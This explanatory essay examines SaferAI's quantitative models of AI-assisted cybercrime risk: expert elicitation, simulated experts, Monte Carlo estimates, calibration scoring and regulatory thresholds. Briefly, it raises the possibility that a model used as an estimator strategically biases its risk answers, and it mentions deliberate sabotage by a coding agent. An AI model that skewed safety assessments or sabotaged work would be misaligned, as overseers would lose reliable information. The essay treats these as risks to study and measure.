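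The other baseline figures are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, most of it the cost of recovery. The expected damage is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

The figure of 200 attempts rests on little data, because gangs do not publish their failures. Murray and colleagues estimated it in three ways. They first estimated 150 from how much work ten people can do. They then used evidence that each criminal succeeds three or four times a year, which at a 10% success rate takes about 35 attempts, or 350 for a gang of ten. Finally, they assumed that a gang needs one ransom payment a month to stay motivated, which gave 400. They settled on 200, with an upper limit of 500.

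But the finished model has a success rate of 6.4%, not 10%, which raises the second and third estimates to about 550 and 625 attempts a year, both above the upper limit. The evidence is about successes, so an analyst who lowers the success rate has to raise the number of attempts. Because the study estimated the rate and the attempts separately, its model gives each gang 13 successes a year instead of the 30 to 40 that the second estimate assumed. With 35 successes, the baseline damage would be $280 million.

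### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The two benchmarks are Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. In the Bayesian network, each benchmark is a root variable whose state is the hardest task the AI can solve. Arrows run from each benchmark to the factors it informs, such as the chance of breaking in for BountyBench and the chance of spreading to other machines for Cybench.

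Some of these links are weak. The study uses Cybench for ransom negotiations even though neither benchmark tests persuasion, and Murray and colleagues doubt that the size of a ransom has much to do with either benchmark.

Murray and colleagues also took a shortcut to find "the hardest task the AI can solve". They ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, partly with a language model's help, and added up the ranks of the tasks that the best AI agent had solved. That agent, OpenAI's Codex, had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, for a total of 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and those from 1 to 15 to 120, so the researchers treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

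The human experts worked with fewer tasks, and the task that most closely matched Codex is ranked 13th in the study's text but 16th in its list. If the list is right, the human estimates for October 2025 assume a more capable AI than the procedure allows.

### Two rounds with nine experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they estimated only the ransomware scenario. For each combination of factor and benchmark task, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten factors and five tasks, this made 50 sets of estimates per round. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop, then each estimated again alone. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts did not have to agree.

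The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, perhaps partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit. The disagreement grew with the difficulty of the tasks. Some experts thought the main barrier to new gangs was acceptance by an established ransomware organization, which AI cannot provide. One such organization, LockBit, had asked new members for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code. The chance that the victim pays was one of the most disputed probabilities, because the experts did not know whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

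A few answers suggest that the estimation task was confusing. One expert estimated a factor with AI assistance at a third of its value without AI. Another gave the same estimate regardless of which tasks the AI could solve.

An earlier pilot shows how differently experts can interpret the same benchmark. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked seven experts, in two groups, to estimate the chance that criminals succeed in creating malware with an AI's help, against a baseline of 25% without it. The researchers dropped two experts' answers because they had misread the question. One of the benchmark's puzzles had taken the fastest human team about four hours. For an AI that could solve it, the three remaining experts in one group estimated 55% to 60%, and the two in the other estimated 33%. The first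 group thought AI would make up for many gangs' lack of technical skill, while the second thought the puzzles revealed little about real attacks, which are less orderly.

The first group's estimates had ranged from 40% to 60% before its discussion. The discussion narrowed that range, but the two groups' estimates remained far apart. A narrow range of estimates after a workshop may therefore reflect which experts took part.

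### Language models as experts

The nine models have many factors and require thousands of estimates. For the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and collected one round of estimates from each.

They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human panel. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less, and they sometimes assigned a smaller effect to a more capable AI. The human panel expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large.

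Estimates that look similar can produce such different totals partly because the models multiply them. If the simulated experts' probability for each of the five estimated attack steps were 6% lower than the human panel's, the chance of success would be 27% lower. If their estimates of the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower.

Agreement among the five personas is weak evidence because they are all the same language model. For example, if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the five gives about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent estimates.

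Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which they call epistemic circularity. The estimator is the same kind of system as the one under assessment, and a capable model might even bias its answers strategically. The overlap is especially close in SaferAI's study, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates and its own Cybench score defined the state of the art on that benchmark. A model from another company would avoid this direct overlap but might share the same blind spots, as AI judges from different companies do. Jackson and colleagues still would not rule out simulated experts, because human experts are scarce. They want researchers to test the simulated experts against known answers and combine them with human oversight.

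### Why the risk fell in two scenarios

The best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It lowered the estimated risk for espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts justified these lower estimates by writing that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

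Part of the fall, however, came from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. They often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. The study calculates the average of an uncertain quantity as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $10 million, which gives a mean of $2.4 million. If a simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely value to $1.1 million, with a range from $0.6 million to $2 million, the model's mean falls by half, to $1.2 million, even though the expert predicted slightly worse attacks.

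We also can't infer much about cyberattacks in general from the count of seven, because Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. They excluded entirely new kinds of attack, which have no baseline. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a model covering only part of the possible harm gives something like a lower bound. That is enough to compare some defences, but a company that wants to show its product is safe needs an upper bound.

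Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risk deserves attention first. Comparisons between steps of one attack seem safer than comparisons between scenarios, because narrowing the ranges affected some scenarios much more than others.

### The ransomware scenario in numbers

The study gives the simulated experts' most likely values for every factor in the ransomware scenario. Multiplying them in the same way as the baseline gives:

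| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Product per year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

The first product differs from the study's $102 million only because of rounding. With the AI of October 2025, damage is about 2.5 times as high as without AI. In the study, each factor's share of an increase is proportional to the logarithm of that factor's growth. The higher chance of success accounts for 59% of this increase, the extra gangs for 20%, the greater damage for 13% and the extra attempts for 8%.

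These products leave out the experts' uncertainty. Murray and colleagues accounted for it with a Monte Carlo simulation of 100,000 runs. Each run drew all its values from the ranges of one randomly chosen expert. For the AI of October 2025, the most likely total was $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For the AI that solves both benchmarks, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

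The simulated $103 million is close to the baseline of $102 million, but this does not mean that AI adds nothing. The most likely value of a product can differ from the product of the most likely values. Suppose three factors each have a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 0.1. Their most likely values multiply to 1, but all three factors equal 1 only 22% of the time. The most likely product is 0.1, which occurs 43% of the time.

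### What the independence assumption hides

Each run of the simulation uses a single expert's estimates, so an expert who expects AI to matter a great deal can raise several factors together. But the simulation treats that expert's uncertainty about each factor as independent of their uncertainty about the others. Jackson and colleagues write that this independence is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A model that is useful for writing malware will probably also be useful for avoiding detection.

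Suppose four factors are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, at 90% confidence, and their middle values multiply to $100 million. If their logarithms follow a bell curve, the results are:

| Correlation between the factors | 90% range for annual damage | Mean annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11 million to $900 million | $244 million |
| 0.5 | $3 million to $3.2 billion | $930 million |
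| 1 | $1.2 million to $8.1 billion | $3.5 billion |

The experts' estimates and the middle value of $100 million are the same in every row, but the mean, which the study calls expected damage, grows more than 14-fold from the first row to the last. Some correlations work in the opposite direction. For instance, if attacks multiply, companies may improve their defences, which lowers the chance of success. Including every correlation between the ten factors that SaferAI's experts estimated would require 45 more numbers, one for each pair.

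Dependence between the steps of an attack is a separate problem, which arises because victims differ. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences. At these companies, the five steps with the lowest chances of success are each 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than average, and at the rest they are 15 points less likely. The average for each step is unchanged, but the chance of completing all nine rises from 6.4% to 10.0%, and the expected damage rises from $102 million to $160 million. A gang that has already broken in and run its code is probably inside a weakly defended company. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts for the chance of each step given success in the step before, which accounts for the dependence if the experts make the right adjustment in their heads.

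### Many narrow questions or one broad one

An analyst could describe an AI model in full and ask experts how much damage it will cause each year, instead of asking them 50 narrow questions. The experts could then allow for anything they considered important. For example, more gangs might join in if attacks became more profitable, and companies that were losing money might spend more on defence. SaferAI's models hold defences fixed and do not link profits to the number of attacks.

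The best argument for the broad question is that narrow ones can hide the disagreement that matters. Suppose two experts agree that AI doubles an attack's chance of success, but one thinks better defences will soon cancel this out and the other thinks the profits will triple the number of attacks. The first expects no change in damage, and the second expects six times as much. If the organizers choose a formula that multiplies the agreed answers, the model will predict twice the damage, which neither expert believes.

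On the other hand, experts who answer a broad question may be imagining different attacks, and readers can't tell this from a single total. Even with the pilot's narrow question, participants had to ask Murray and colleagues how strong the target's defences were, how skilled the gang was at using AI, and how long it had. A broad question leaves much more unspecified. Defenders can also use narrow answers to see which step to make harder, and researchers can test those answers one at a time.

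The broad question seems better for estimating the total, because a reaction missing from the formula can outweigh everything in it, but the narrow questions are more useful for choosing defences. Asking the same experts both kinds of question would take little extra effort. If the two totals differed by a factor of ten, the organizers could ask which reactions the experts had allowed for and add those to the model.

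### Scoring the experts

Neither kind of question shows which experts to trust. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as someone who knows that others disagree arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group could be far from the truth.

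Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, scores experts against facts. Before estimating unknown quantities, experts answer calibration questions from their own field, to which the organizers know the answers or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a 90% range. A well-calibrated expert's ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten. An expert whose ranges contain it only five times in ten gets a very low accuracy score, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 tries. The method also scores experts on how narrow their ranges are, since a very wide range is almost certain to contain the true value but says little about it. An expert's weight is the accuracy score multiplied by the narrowness score, or zero if the accuracy score is too low.

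Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the method on 33 studies. They calculated the weights from 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. On a combined measure of accuracy and narrowness, the weighted estimates beat a plain average of the experts in 26 of the 33, a result that would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The advantage came from narrower ranges, but on accuracy alone the plain average did somewhat better. Weighting is therefore mainly worth doing when a plain average gives ranges too wide to act on.

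A company with a coding agent is well placed to use this method, because it can get answers within days. It could ask its experts:

- How many of the next 200 planted dangerous commands will reviewers approve?
- How often will the agent propose the same change again after a rejection?
- What share of next week's tool calls will fail without an error message?
- Of the harmful actions that the check misses in a new test, how many will a second check also miss?

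These questions test how well someone understands the pipeline's everyday failures, but they are a weaker test of that person's judgment about a failure nobody has seen, such as deliberate sabotage by the model. The company could ask simulated experts the same questions, as long as the answers did not exist when the language model simulating the experts was trained.

Good calibration questions are harder to find for cybercrime because sources disagree even about the past. In the figures Murray and colleagues collected, the security firm Coveware put the mean ransom payment in early 2025 at about $550,000, while its competitor CrowdStrike put the average for 2024 at $2.73 million. Whether an expert's estimate counts as accurate could depend on which firm's figures are used to score it.

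### What regulators ask for

The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to do risk modeling and risk estimation using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define that term, and researchers have not agreed on a definition either. An American aviation rule, cited in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), is more precise. It requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

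Jackson and several co-authors proposed a Bayesian network built around such a limit. It calculates the probability that an AI-assisted cyber threat crosses a set threshold, and a high enough probability triggers a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The network includes variables for defences and safeguards, which SaferAI's models leave out. It describes individual attacks in less detail, so it is less useful for deciding which step of an attack to make harder.

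A threshold also requires a rule about uncertainty. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that the ransomware scenario would cause less than $1 billion of damage a year. The AI of October 2025 would fail because the upper end of its 90% range is $1.7 billion, even though the most likely figure is $100 million. A developer could pass by making real improvements, but also by hiring experts who give ranges that are too narrow, so the regulator has good reason to demand the experts' calibration scores too.

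Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues avoid exact figures. According to Murray and colleagues, their framework places both the likelihood and the severity of a harm in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, and combines these in a matrix with ten risk levels. For likelihood it suggests

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented values of 90%, 10% and 1% gives 0.09%. An assessor using tenfold bands would record only that the result lies between 0.01% and 0.1%. If the last value were 2%, the result would be 0.18%, one band higher. Assessors who use bands don't have to defend a second decimal place, but the uncertainty remains. The 90% range for the ransomware scenario, from $9 million to $1.7 billion, spans four tenfold bands, so placing it in one would hide most of the experts' uncertainty.

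The framework has a broader scope than SaferAI's nine scenarios. It identifies hazards by examining an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, rather than starting from a list of known attacks. Murray and colleagues think this approach may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### Testing a model without accidents

An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models cannot be tested this way, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened and the models are meant to prevent them. SaferAI's scenarios are more ordinary, but cybercrime records are too patchy for a good test and rarely show whether AI played a part.

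Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead. In an uplift study, researchers give the same task to people with and without an AI and compare how often they succeed. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts expected the AI of October 2025 to raise the chance of breaking in from 60% to about 66%. If they were right, researchers would need about 1,000 attempts with the AI and 1,000 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experts expected the AI that solves both benchmarks to raise the chance to 77%, and about 120 attempts of each kind would be enough to detect that. The largest effects, which matter most, therefore need the fewest attempts to detect, but researchers can test them only once the AI exists.

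Such a trial could not show how many new gangs would form or whether companies would defend themselves better. Estimating these effects requires counts of real attacks over several years. Jackson and colleagues also expect attacks carried out without AI, which serve as the baseline, to become harder to find as criminals make AI part of their normal work. Researchers may then have to recruit people to work without AI to learn what difference it makes.
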